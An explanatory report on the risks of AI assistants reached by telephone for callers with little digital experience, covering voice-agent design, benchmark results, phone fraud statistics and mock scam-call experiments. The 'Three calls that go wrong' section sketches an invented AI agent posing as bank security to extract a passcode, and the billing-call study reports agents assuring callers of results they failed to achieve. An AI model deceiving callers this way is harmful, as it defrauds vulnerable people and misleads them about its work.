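# Safety risks of AI assistants reached by telephone for people with little digital experience

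## How an AI assistant works over a phone line, and who calls it

A phone-line assistant is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation over an ordinary telephone call. Callers can use a landline or a cheap keypad phone, and they need no screen, app or internet connection. Companies and governments have opened such lines partly to reach people who seldom use digital services, including many older adults and rural callers with basic phones. These callers face three main risks. Criminals can use voice AI against them (misuse), someone can pose as a person, institution or assistant they trust (impersonation), and they can act on an assistant's answer when it is wrong or when the assistant is not suited to the question (overreliance). Few researchers have studied inexperienced callers using a capable assistant by phone, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects such as phone fraud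 and trust in spoken answers.

### One call, step by step

A woman with a landline who wants to know how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge can dial the assistant's number and ask. The telephone network carries her voice as a narrow band of sound, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, although human speech reaches much higher. People can still understand each other, but the call loses much of the hiss that separates an "s" from an "f", which is one reason people spell out names on the phone. Some newer networks carry a wider band.

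The call then crosses from the telephone network to the internet. Bandwidth's *OpenAI Realtime SIP Integration*, a phone carrier's guide for developers, describes how a person rings an ordinary number, the carrier forwards the call to an OpenAI address that accepts internet calls, and an AI agent answers. In the guide's example, the agent later transfers the caller to a human member of staff (a handover).

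The older design runs three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Most practical spoken systems still work this way, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), and the delays add up because each stage waits for the one before it. Errors also pass from one stage to the next, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) attributes to developers tuning each stage separately. If the recognizer writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the language model will give a sensible answer to the wrong question. The language model also never receives the caller's intonation because it works only from text, according to *C3* (2025), a test of spoken-dialogue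 systems.

Newer systems process speech directly. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes a single model that interprets sound, decides what to do and replies in speech. It also describes GPT-Live, which can listen and talk at the same time while a separate model does the reasoning. OpenAI still recommends the three-stage chain to operators who want to inspect the text between stages. An operator who can read a reply before the synthesizer speaks it can stop a bad one from reaching an inexperienced caller.

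Neither design handles calls as reliably as a good text system handles typed requests. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers brought 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks to voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, over sound compressed to telephone quality. The agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear American speech and no background noise, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. Accents considerably reduced the share of tasks xAI's agent completed but barely affected Google's, so how well a line serves a caller with a strong accent may depend on which company's model the operator bought.

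Those agents date from the winter of 2025–26. Later in 2026, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues tested fourteen voice systems in *VAmoS Part Deux* on simulated calls to a utility's billing line, and the best system completed 44.7% of them. Street noise did no harm. But many people phone from a room with the television on, and a television in the background cut completion across all systems from 38.7% in quiet to 8.6%, because agents mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it, or stopped mid-reply.

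The low totals should be read with care because both teams used software in place of human callers, and both come largely from companies with products in this market. Meyer and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult tasks, with two to four requests per call and real changes to make in an account. A question about rice is far easier, and these figures don't measure how often a simple spoken answer is wrong.

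### 1-800-ChatGPT and its forerunners

The best-known general-purpose line is 1-800-ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened in the United States on December 18, 2024. It uses OpenAI's direct speech technology rather than the three-stage chain. Shibu's *Hello Again, It's ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI staff called the line from an iPhone, a flip phone and a landline during the launch broadcast. Laptop Mag's *New ChatGPT feature makes every phone an AI phone* predicted, without a count of actual callers, that the line would help rural, lower-income and older people.

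Callers to OpenAI's phone line don't need an account. By September 2026, callers in the United States and Canada got 30 free minutes a month, up from 15 at launch, and the minimum age was 13, according to the service's help page, *1-800-ChatGPT*. OpenAI still calls the line experimental.

At launch, calls opened with an announcement: "Hi, I'm ChatGPT, an AI assistant. Our conversation may be reviewed for safety" (Brice, 2024, *OpenAI says it's not using voice data or transcripts of calls*). The voice added that anyone who stayed on the line agreed to OpenAI's terms and privacy policy. OpenAI stores calls and transcripts for a limited period, may review them for safety and to prevent abuse, and links them to the phone number. On a shared landline, a whole household's conversations are therefore linked to one number. A spokesperson told Brice in 2024 that the company was not training its models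 on the calls and had no current plans to, though Brice noted that the privacy policy allowed for a change.

Much of the information and help a careful caller would want is online, where it is little use to someone who phoned because she has no internet connection. The help page warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and asks people to check important information, but the launch greeting, as Brice recorded it, had no such warning. A caller whose number OpenAI has blocked must appeal through a button on a web page. Someone who uses up the free minutes can continue in the app. The remedies for background noise include a setting in the iPhone's control panel.

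The early service's knowledge also stopped at October 2023, and it could not search for anything newer, so it gave vague or flawed answers to questions about current matters such as the weather, RetailWire reported. Callers could hear little sign of this weakness in the voice. In Sherwood News' *Call Now! 1-800-CHATGPT*, a reporter who tried the line found the conversation fairly natural, with little delay.

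Google put an assistant on the phone before OpenAI did. In 2007 it opened GOOG-411, a free line for finding local businesses, and used callers' voices to improve its speech recognition. In September 2019 it announced a line in India with the phone company Vodafone-Idea, for people with 2G phones and no data plan. Customers could call one free number at any hour and ask, in Hindi or English, about cricket scores, traffic or homework. A pilot in Kanpur and Lucknow had already served thousands of people, according to *Google Assistant is Now Only a Phone Call Away in India*.

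An earlier service in Colombia, My Line, also let callers use Google Assistant, but Google did not run it. VentureBeat reported that two outside firms, Cainkade and MullenLowe, built it for poor and rural residents at the Colombian government's initiative, and that callers made 35,000 calls within about a month of its trial launch. My Line used the older chained design, in which one company's service turned speech into text, Cainkade's software passed the text along, and Google's assistant supplied the answer.

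These lines mostly handled short factual questions. A language model will discuss nearly anything, including a caller's symptoms or debts, so a phone line has more uses and a bad answer can do more harm. Newer services that discuss such matters in more depth include Bharat-VISTAAR, the Indian government's assistant for farmers, and programs that call older people to check on them.

### What a call takes away

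An AI answer on a screen may include links to sources. The text stays visible, so the reader can recheck a dose or a date, show it to a relative, or take ten minutes to think. A logo and a web address give some indication of who runs the service.

A caller hears the answer but has no text to reread. She can ask for it again, but a language model may word it differently the second time, and she has to rely on memory to notice any change. She can take notes if she has a pen ready. Pausing is awkward because the assistant may take silence as its turn to speak, and the free minutes keep running. Any service can claim to be ChatGPT, so the best evidence of who is speaking is the number she dialed, provided she got it from a reliable source.

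This loss is limited, because people who read AI summaries on a screen seldom click on the sources either. But callers lose the option of checking on the spot, which matters most when something already seems odd.

The loss is clearest when the assistant has to act as well as answer. In the billing calls that Meyer and colleagues ran, the simulated caller reported that its goal was met in 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed the task in 54.2% of them. The caller heard an assurance such as "your payment is recorded" but could not see whether the agent had recorded the right amount, or any amount. A person would sometimes ask a follow-up question that the simulated caller did not, but would also have had no account page to look at during the call.

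### Who counts as less digitally experienced

A less digitally experienced user is someone of any age who seldom or never uses the internet, a smartphone or AI tools. Researchers and journalists often use "older" to mean "inexperienced". In the United States, the two groups overlap less than they once did. In 2000, 14% of Americans aged 65 and over used the internet. By 2026, 89% did, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,511 adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) takes its phone figures from the same survey.

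| US adults, 2026 | Use the internet | Own a smartphone | Own a cellphone but no smartphone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18–29 | 99% | 97% | 1% |
| Aged 65 and over | 89% | 79% | 14% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 91% | 80% | 12% |
| High school education or less | 93% | 84% | 11% |
| Rural | 95% | 88% | 8% |

Low income and little schooling are associated with having a basic phone almost as strongly as age is. The internet column probably understates inexperience, because it counts people who go online twice a year the same as people who are constantly online.

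Experience with AI is separate from other digital experience. In Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), 77% of people aged 65 and over and 34% of those under 30 had never used a chatbot. By that test alone, half the country is inexperienced, so it matters which kind of inexperience a study measured. Someone who banks online but has never tried ChatGPT is in a different position from someone who has never used a web browser.

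Many people who don't use chatbots are wary of them. Among Americans who never use chatbots, 76% gave doubts about accuracy as a reason, while 55% said they didn't know how to use them. But people who express doubts in a survey may still trust a friendly voice during a call.

Most fraud research sorts people by age and does not record their digital experience. A finding about people over 70 therefore includes many who shop and bank online, and leaves out a 45-year-old farmhand with a keypad phone. The problem is worse in experiments that recruit online, because every participant, however old, was comfortable enough with the internet to sign up. American figures also apply poorly to other countries. When Google announced its Indian phone line, it said hundreds of millions of Indians used 2G phones, far too many for all of them to be old.

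### Who rang whom

A call is inbound when the person phones the service and outbound when the service phones the person. On an inbound call, the person chooses which number to dial, and the danger is that the number came from an unreliable source. On an outbound call, the person can judge who is calling only by the voice and the number on the display.

The number that caller ID shows can be false because the calling side supplies it. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes caller-ID spoofing in *Caller ID Spoofing* (2023) as deliberately falsifying the information sent to the display. A fraudster can make the number of a bank or a government office appear. A call from overseas can also appear to come from a local number, as the FCC warned in *Protect Yourself Against ‘Neighbor Spoofing’* (2018).

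Phone companies cannot block every call whose displayed number differs from the real one, because some differences are legitimate. Verizon's *Caller ID spoofing* explains that ride-hailing firms such as Lyft mask numbers to protect the privacy of drivers and passengers. Phone companies use call authentication, a set of technical checks between them, to try to establish whether a call comes from the number it displays.

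The usual advice to people who answer a call is simpler. The FCC's *Avoid Spoofing Scams* tells them to hang up and call back on a number from a bill, a statement or an official website. This replaces an outbound call with an inbound one that the person makes themselves. It works without a smartphone, though someone who is offline will need a bill or statement to find the number.

### Three calls that go wrong

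The three risks are easiest to tell apart in examples, and the ones here are invented.

**Misuse.** Vishing, or voice phishing, is fraud by phone call in which the caller poses as someone trusted to get money or information. For example, an AI agent might call a widower's landline, claim to be from his bank's security team, and tell him that someone is emptying his account. The agent, one of hundreds that a criminal is running at once, would answer his questions, stay calm when he got flustered, and ask him to read out a passcode. AI may make this old fraud cheaper, since a criminal no longer needs a person for every conversation. The calls can reach people who have never used an AI service, so closing every legitimate phone-line assistant would not protect them.

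Fraudsters can impersonate an AI phone service. For example, a woman who calls an AI line every week might get a call from a voice much like the one she knows, telling her that her free minutes have run out and that she can restore them by giving a card number. Because callers know the real service only by its voice and greeting, a fraudster has little else to imitate. Fraudsters can also pose as a relative, sometimes using a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. Impersonation overlaps with misuse, and the widower's call involved both. A person reading from a script can also pose as an assistant without using AI, so better controls on voice AI would not remove all of this risk.

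Callers can rely too heavily on an assistant even when it is genuine. For example, a man calls the correct number to ask when applications close for help with his heating bill. The assistant gives him last year's date in a warm, fluent voice. He writes it down and applies before that date, but finds that the scheme closed two weeks earlier. Nobody deceived him, and hanging up and calling back would have connected him to the same assistant, quite possibly with the same wrong date.

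## What complaint records and surveys show about phone fraud and age

Criminals defrauded people by phone long before they had AI voices. American agencies have collected victims' complaints for more than 25 years, which provides a baseline for judging what voice AI might add to phone fraud. However, like most fraud researchers, the agencies group victims by age rather than by digital experience.

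### The reported losses

In 2025, people aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and reported losing $7.748 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is an average of about $38,500 per complaint. Complaints from this age group rose 37% from the previous year, and losses rose 59%.

That average overstates the typical loss, because 12,444 of these people lost more than $100,000 each. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate complaint database and publishes medians, which a few huge losses barely affect. In 2024, people aged 60 and over filed 109,580 reports of losing money, totaling nearly $2.4 billion, or about $21,900 per report. The FTC (2025) found that the median loss was $900. Losses above $100,000 made up 5% of the reports and 68% of the money lost.

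Older people reported losing just over $3 billion in 2025, and about 123,000 of their reports involved a loss (Rijo, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, 2026). Most of the losses were under $1,000 (Money Talks News, *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older*, 2026). But 6,769 people lost $100,000 or more, up from 1,136 in 2020 (Inland News Today, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*, 2026). This group accounted for 70% of the money lost in 2025.

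Adding the FBI and FTC totals together would count some losses twice, since a victim can complain to both agencies.

### Fraud that starts with a phone call

The FBI sorts complaints by type of crime and does not separate those that began with a phone call. The table gives five of the FBI's categories for people aged 60 and over, with averages calculated from its totals.

| Type of crime, victims 60 and over, 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint |
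| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 16,926 | $3,519 million | $207,900 |
| Tech or customer support | 21,333 | $1,041 million | $48,800 |
| Confidence or romance | 10,188 | $584 million | $57,300 |
| Government impersonation | 8,628 | $413 million | $47,900 |
| Phishing or spoofing | 48,064 | $77 million | $1,600 |

The $7.7 billion can't be used to measure phone fraud, although news stories about older victims often lead with it. Investment fraud accounts for 45% of the money. In the cryptocurrency schemes that dominate this category, criminals typically make contact by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, then steer the victim to a fake trading platform. Someone who has only a landline is unlikely to encounter these schemes. The phishing category doesn't isolate phone fraud either, because the FBI defines it to include emails and texts as well as calls.

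The FTC asks people who report fraud how the scammer first made contact. Among people of all ages who reported losing money in 2025, 11% said the fraud began with a phone call, compared with 31% for a website or app and 28% for social media, according to an FTC analysis from April 2026. Social media fraud cost the most in every age group except people aged 80 and over, who lost the most to phone fraud.

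Phone fraud is less common than online fraud, but its victims typically lose more. In 2024, older people's median loss was $2,210 when the fraud began with a call and $650 when it began on social media. Of the phone frauds in which older people lost money, 40% involved someone posing as a business, 23% involved someone posing as a government agency, and 15% involved prizes, sweepstakes or lotteries.

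In a common version of the business scam, a caller posing as a bank employee tells the victim to move money to keep it "safe". Some victims deposit cash in a Bitcoin machine on the caller's instructions, so a loss in cryptocurrency doesn't prove that the victim was comfortable using the internet.

FTC staff phone some people who seem to be in the middle of a scam by criminals posing as the FTC. Many older victims tell the staff that threats of legal action made them act before they could think or consult their family. The staff also find it hard to convince people that they are the real officials and the earlier callers were frauds, because a genuine outbound call is as hard to verify as a fraudulent one.

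According to Quartz (2026), roughly one million Americans reported impostor scams in 2025, including scams that didn't happen by phone. About four in five of them had lost no money, and the median loss among the rest was $700. People lost $3.5 billion to impostor scams that year and $7.9 billion to investment scams, according to FTC testimony to Congress.

South Korean police treat voice phishing as a distinct crime, which avoids the American problem of separating it from online fraud. They recorded about 20,800 cases in 2024, with losses of roughly 850 billion won, or about 41 million won (some $30,000) per case. Online investment schemes can't explain this high average, though a few very large losses may inflate it.

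### Whether older people fall victim more often

Ross, Grossman and Schryer reviewed the research in 2014 and found no compelling evidence that older people fall victim to consumer fraud disproportionately often. Many people assume that they do, and psychologists have had reason to expect it because memory and some kinds of reasoning tend to decline with age.

The best-known estimate of how often older adults experience fraud comes from Burnes and colleagues (2017), who pooled twelve American studies covering 41,711 people. They concluded that fraud affects about 1 in 18 cognitively intact older adults living in the community each year. Studies that described specific kinds of fraud found that 7.1% of people had been victims, while those that asked a single general question found 3.6%. Some people presumably forget an incident until a question describes it, or never thought of it as fraud.

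This estimate covers all fraud, not only phone fraud. It excludes people with dementia and care home residents, who may be easier to deceive. It also has no younger comparison group, so it doesn't settle the dispute about age.

FTC complaints allow a comparison between age groups, and they support Ross and colleagues on frequency. Relative to population size, people aged 60 and over reported losing money less often in 2024 than people aged 18 to 59. They were much more likely to report a scam that had cost them nothing, most often a phone scam. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, or may be more willing to report a scam they have spotted.

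The overall rate is a poor guide to phone fraud, however. Online shopping scams are the most common kind of loss at every age, and older people report fewer of them than younger people do. But older people were more likely to report losing money to several other kinds of fraud: five times as likely for tech support scams, nearly three times as likely for prize or lottery scams, and 36% more likely for government impersonation. Prize scams and government impersonation are also two of the three most common ways that older people lose money by phone. Older people could therefore be at greater risk of phone fraud even if their overall risk of fraud is lower.

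The evidence for the popular belief is firmer on the size of losses. Dividing the FBI's loss totals by the number of complaints gives an average of about $5,000 for people in their twenties, $11,100 for those in their thirties, $17,700 in their forties, $29,600 in their fifties and $38,500 at 60 and over. The average rises steadily with age, with no sudden jump in old age, as expected if criminals take more from people who have more. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) makes this point, noting that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about half of the country's wealth.

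Wealth may not fully explain why the oldest people report the largest losses. In the FTC's 2024 data, people aged 80 and over had the highest median loss of any age group, at $1,650. But relatives, carers or other people filed about 16% of the reports for this group, a far larger share than for any younger group, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Relatives are less likely to contact the government about a $50 loss than about the loss of a parent's savings, so some of the apparent difference between the very old and everyone else may come from who files the reports.

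Complaint records also don't show separately how often criminals call older people and how often those calls succeed. A retired person who is home all day and answers every call might take ten scam calls for each one that reaches a commuter. Researchers at Rush University in Chicago controlled exposure by making mock scam calls to older people.

### How much goes unreported

Most victims never complain to an official body. In one analysis of FTC surveys, only 4.8% of victims said they had reported the fraud to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about businesses. As a rough check, if 1 in 18 of the roughly 80 million Americans aged 60 and over are victims each year, that is more than 4 million people. The FTC's 123,000 loss reports from that age group are a small fraction of that number, even allowing for the more than half of all fraud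 reports that leave out the victim's age.

The FTC estimates unreported losses using a study by the economist Devesh Raval, who matched customer records from nine of the agency's court cases against its complaint database. About 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% had complained where it was higher. For 2024, the FTC divided $154 million in reported small losses by 0.020 to get $7.7 billion, and $12.6 billion in reported larger losses by 0.067 to get about $188 billion. The total is roughly $196 billion for all ages, of which the FTC attributes $81.5 billion to older people.

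For its low estimate, the FTC assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, which reduces older people's share of the losses to $10.1 billion. Rijo reported that the same two methods give a low estimate of $13.3 billion and a high estimate of $119.5 billion for 2025.

Both ends of that range are unrealistic. The high estimate applies a reporting rate from smaller frauds to large ones. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, but losses that large made up 93% of the money reported in 2024. The low estimate assumes that every victim of a large fraud reported it, even those too ashamed to tell their children. The true figure is probably several times the reported $3 billion, but the evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

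People with little digital experience may be especially likely to be missing from complaint records. The FBI's complaint center takes complaints through a website, so a victim who has never used the internet needs someone else to file one. The FTC also takes reports by phone, which should help, but the design of its website still affects who reports. When the agency made its reporting site easier to use, complaints rose substantially, and the economists Grosz and Raval found that older people's share grew more than any other age group's. The previous version had evidently discouraged some of them from reporting.

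Complaint records and surveys don't clearly show whether inexperience with technology protects people from fraud or exposes them to it. A farmhand with a keypad phone never sees the fake investment advertisements that cost older Americans large sums. But he may know less about current scams and have no easy way to look up a suspicious number while the caller waits. If he loses $400 and tells nobody, the loss won't appear in any agency's records.

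### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2.2% of all complaints. They came from people of all ages and involved losses of $893 million. Investigators did not necessarily confirm that the criminals had used AI.

Most of this money had little to do with phone calls either. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, often involving fake videos of celebrities or chat messages written by software. In tech support fraud and government impersonation, which resemble phone fraud more closely, 834 of about 80,200 complaints mentioned AI, or roughly 1%. "Distress" scams, in which a criminal may use a voice clone to imitate a relative in trouble, attract a great deal of attention, but the FBI put losses to them at just over $5 million, a very small part of the reported total.

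People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $352 million. They mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Criminals may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be slower to suspect it. The second explanation is plausible for people who have never used a chatbot and do not know how natural a synthetic voice can sound.

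The FBI believes the true number is higher. It compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and treats the gap as proof that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. But the gap would be the same if criminals had carried out most of those frauds without AI. Victims can also make the opposite mistake and blame a cloned voice when a human impostor fooled them over a poor line. The FBI has no earlier figures for older people's AI-related complaints, so the 2025 count can't show whether such fraud is growing.

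## Field experiments with mock scam calls and advance warnings

Researchers place mock scam calls, which are harmless imitations of fraud calls, to see how people respond. The researchers know who got a call and what each person did, so the results don't depend on victims noticing, remembering or admitting a fraud. The method only works on people who don't know they are taking part, which raises ethical concerns, and few teams have tried it.

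### An invented agency calls 644 older people

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers contacted 644 people around Chicago in October and November 2021, posing as the US Retirement Protection Task Force, an agency they had made up. The participants, whose mean age was 85.6, all belonged to a long-running Rush University study of aging that recruits mainly from retirement communities, retirement homes and subsidized housing. They had agreed to yearly tests of memory and thinking, but nobody had told them about the mock scam.

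The story was that someone had tried to change a file affecting the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits. Each person got two letters with a request to confirm their account details by phoning a toll-free number or visiting a website. The 223 people with a valid email address on file got the same message by email. A live agent also tried twice to phone everyone to ask whether the change was genuine.

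Of the 644 participants, 186 answered a call and 17 rang the toll-free number. Yu and colleagues grouped all 644 by what happened on the phone.

| | Did not engage | Engaged with skepticism | Engaged without skepticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 441 (68.5%) | 97 (15.1%) | 106 (16.4%) |
| Financial literacy questions answered correctly | 74.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Scam-awareness score, 1 to 7 (higher means less aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
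| Cognition (standard units) | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |

The 16.4% is a loose measure of harm because it includes anyone who talked to the agent without voicing doubt, anyone who confirmed that they hadn't changed their account, name or address, and anyone who gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Someone who only says they haven't moved has given a criminal very little. Close to 5% of the 644, or about 30 people, gave the digits. But two-thirds of the sample never spoke to the agent. Among the 203 who did, just over half showed no skepticism, and roughly one in seven gave the digits.

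Yu and colleagues have good reason to think the real risk is higher. Their agent applied none of the pressure that fraudsters use, and a criminal would use the name of a real agency. Their participants were also well educated, with 16 years of schooling on average. The 441 people who never engaged were not necessarily cautious. Some may screen their calls, but others may have been out or slow to reach the phone.

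Scam awareness had the most robust link with how participants responded. People who engaged without skepticism scored 0.31 points worse on scam awareness than those who engaged skeptically (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.58) and 7.2 percentage points lower on financial literacy. The link with cognition was weaker. The skeptics had the highest cognition scores, but they differed clearly only from the people who never engaged. After Yu and colleagues excluded the 82 participants with dementia, the unskeptical group still had the lowest scam awareness, but the differences in financial literacy and cognition became too small to distinguish from chance.

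Education, income, loneliness and general trust in other people made no detectable difference. Neither did age, although everyone in the sample was at least 64.

Only 35% of the participants had an email address on file, and Yu and colleagues found that many had limited internet access, which is partly why they concentrated on the phone calls. The sample is therefore unusually close to the less digitally experienced people who might phone an AI assistant. However, some participants may use the internet without having given Rush an email address, and the comparison between the groups doesn't include internet use. The sample was also 92% white and included no younger people with basic phones.

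### The 17 people who rang the number

People usually call a phone-line assistant themselves, so the participants who called the fake agency are especially relevant. Twelve of those 17 (71%) were in the unskeptical group, compared with 94 of the 186 (51%) who answered the agent's call. Yu and colleagues took this to suggest that "older adults who called in were more vulnerable to scams".

The numbers are too small to settle that. The usual test compares the gap between the two rates with the gap that chance alone tends to produce. Across both groups, 106 of 203 people, or 52.2%, were unskeptical, which gives:

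z = (0.706 − 0.505) ÷ √[0.522 × 0.478 × (1/17 + 1/186)] = 0.201 ÷ 0.127 ≈ 1.6

A z of 1.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. If people who rang in were no different from people who answered, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 11 times in 100, and researchers normally want fewer than 5. Taken alone, 12 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 87%. If three of the twelve had asked what the agency was, the rate would have been an unremarkable 53%. The experiment would have needed around 60 people to ring in to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

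With more callers, the people who rang could still easily be more trusting than those who answered the agent's calls, even if dialing a number does not make anyone less cautious. The researchers sent the letters to all 644 people, but those who thought the letters looked wrong presumably threw them away, and the people who rang were the ones whom the letter had worried or convinced. The agent's calls reached suspicious and unsuspicious people alike.

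This explanation is no more reassuring for the operator of a phone-line assistant, because its callers have also selected themselves by seeing a number somewhere, trusting it and dialing it. A criminal who prints a false number on a convincing letter may get few calls, but the people who do call already believe the letter. The FCC's advice to hang up and call back helps only if they get the number from somewhere other than the letter that alarmed them.

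Outbound calls still did most of the damage in this experiment. They produced 94 unskeptical conversations, while the letters and emails together produced 12.

### Scam calls to university staff

People younger than 80 also fall for such calls. In March 2017, Tu, Doupé and colleagues sent automated calls to the work phones of 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University (*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, 2019). A recorded message described a problem and asked the person to press 1, then to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. To protect participants, the system recorded that someone had pressed a key, but not which key.

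In all, 148 people (4.9%) entered at least one digit. Tu and colleagues excluded the 37 who said afterwards that the call hadn't convinced them, and counted the remaining 111 (3.7%) as possibly tricked. Each of the ten versions of the call went to 300 phones. The five below all used a synthesized male voice with an American accent.

| Story | Number displayed | Possibly tricked, out of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
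| Tax lawsuit | Washington, DC | 2 |
| Tax lawsuit | Local | 6 |
| Tax lawsuit | Toll-free | 12 |
| Pay withheld | Local | 21 |
| Pay withheld | Local, with the name "W-2 Administration" | 31 |

When both calls came from a local number, a message from an invented university office about withheld pay tricked more than three times as many people as one about a tax lawsuit. Tu and colleagues single out caller-ID spoofing as the key factor, but their evidence for it is uneven. A toll-free number tricked significantly more people than a Washington one (adjusted p = 0.04). Calls that also displayed an office name tricked 31 people, compared with 21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.59). A recorded human voice tricked 6 people and a synthesized one tricked 2, too few to show which voice is more effective.

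After the system called them, 112 people in the university experiment rang back the number it had left on their phones and heard the same recording.

About 5% of the people in each experiment gave up digits, but this doesn't mean that age and experience make no difference. Most of the university calls reached voicemail, a recording can't reassure someone who has doubts, and the older participants in Chicago had also received letters. Some university staff may also have typed false digits. Still, a payroll problem worries an employee much as a Medicare problem worries a retiree. The university staff had office jobs and presumably used computers every day, yet one in ten of the phones that received the most effective version of the call produced a possible victim.

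### Warning people by phone

If low scam awareness makes people easier to deceive, telling them about scams should help. Yu and colleagues' data can't show this, because people who know little about scams may differ from others in ways nobody measured. Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested directly whether warnings help by using forewarning, or telling people about a scam before they encounter it.

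The researchers started with 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as victims of telemarketing scams, according to *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024). The researchers did not ask the participants for consent, according to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*. Elderly volunteers phoned the participants from an anti-fraud call center run by AARP, the American association for older people. They warned some participants about the scam that the researchers planned to use later and others about a different scam. They only chatted about television with a comparison group.

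Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned with the mock scam described in the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*. The caller said that the person qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would help with the application for $279. A real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number at this point, but the caller asked only whether the person would accept a package containing information and an invoice. The researchers coded each reply as outright acceptance, skeptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal or outright refusal.

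Both warnings reduced outright acceptance compared with the chat about television. The warning about the same scam also increased outright refusals. The warning about a different scam instead increased skeptical acceptances, in which people had doubts but let the package come. This protects people less than refusing does, because although they haven't paid anything yet, the fraudster has another chance to persuade them.

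The warning about the same scam worked when the mock call came after two weeks, but not after four. The warning about a different scam still worked after four weeks. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), from the FTC's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, offers a possible reason: people may remember the gist of a warning longer than its details. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 895 people were divided by three kinds of phone call and two delays into six groups averaging 150 at most, so the pattern may be due to chance.

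A 2003 AARP trial had already found that a phone warning helped over a shorter period. Volunteers reached 119 people listed on call sheets that the FBI had seized from fraudsters. Jensen and colleagues recount that those who heard a warning were significantly less susceptible to a fraudulent sales pitch within the next five days.

AARP's work also suggests what to tell people. According to the FTC's advisory group, people who made their own plan for ending a sales call responded less to a later pitch. Asking people to imagine someone in a black ski mask at the door demanding money did not help. A plan can be one sentence to say before hanging up, and it works on any telephone.

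Other experiments found that the effect of warnings faded faster. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had callers tell 48 employees that their computers were sending out spam and that a program from a certain website would fix it. Among employees who had received no warning, 46% (12 of 26) downloaded and ran the program. Only 9% (1 of 11) of those warned one week earlier did so, compared with 55% (6 of 11) of those warned two weeks earlier. These groups were small enough that a few individuals could change the result. In an experiment described in *Psychological manipulation*, from the British security research center CREST, an information campaign cut the share of staff who handed over their office keys from 59% to 37%, but this effect also disappeared when the researchers waited longer.

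Warnings may be less effective against real criminals than these trials suggest. The mock calls were fairly polite, and the FTC's advisory group cites research in which strong emotion made it harder for people to recall an earlier warning and act on it. A caller who says the police are on their way is trying to provoke such emotion. Researchers have tested warnings against conversational AI callers in separate studies.

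### Reaching people who are offline

Volunteers can call anyone with a phone, but calls take time and cost more than online lessons. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested online lessons in a trial with 1,976 American adults. Some watched a three-minute video about the tactics of investment fraud, some read the same information as text, and some got no lesson. All then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one genuine offer.

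People who had no lesson rated the frauds slightly higher than the genuine offer, at 5.41 on average compared with 5.14. Those who read the text rated the frauds 3.03, and those who watched the video rated them 3.21. Six months later the benefit had disappeared, except among people who had received a reminder after three months.

Text alone may even have backfired for people with lower financial literacy or cognitive ability. After six months, they saw less risk of losing money in the fraudulent offers than similar people who had received no lesson did. This is a concern for leaflets aimed at inexperienced callers. Burke and colleagues found no such problem with the video. Spoken warnings might avoid it too, but this trial didn't test them over the phone.

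Burke and colleagues' participants came from a research panel that gives a tablet, internet access and training to members who lack them. The trial therefore probably included some people who used to be offline, but an ordinary online campaign would not reach people who are still offline. The trial also measured what people said about hypothetical investments, which is very different from how they respond to a caller who claims to be from their bank.

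Online warnings can also fail with people who do use the internet. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a message through its online banking site, mainly to customers over 40, telling them to hang up if a caller asked for personal information or login codes. Jensen and colleagues compared 247 customers defrauded in the six months before or after the message with 1,200 other customers, and found no sign that the message had reduced fraud. Of the 247 cases, 149 involved vishing, or fraud by phone.

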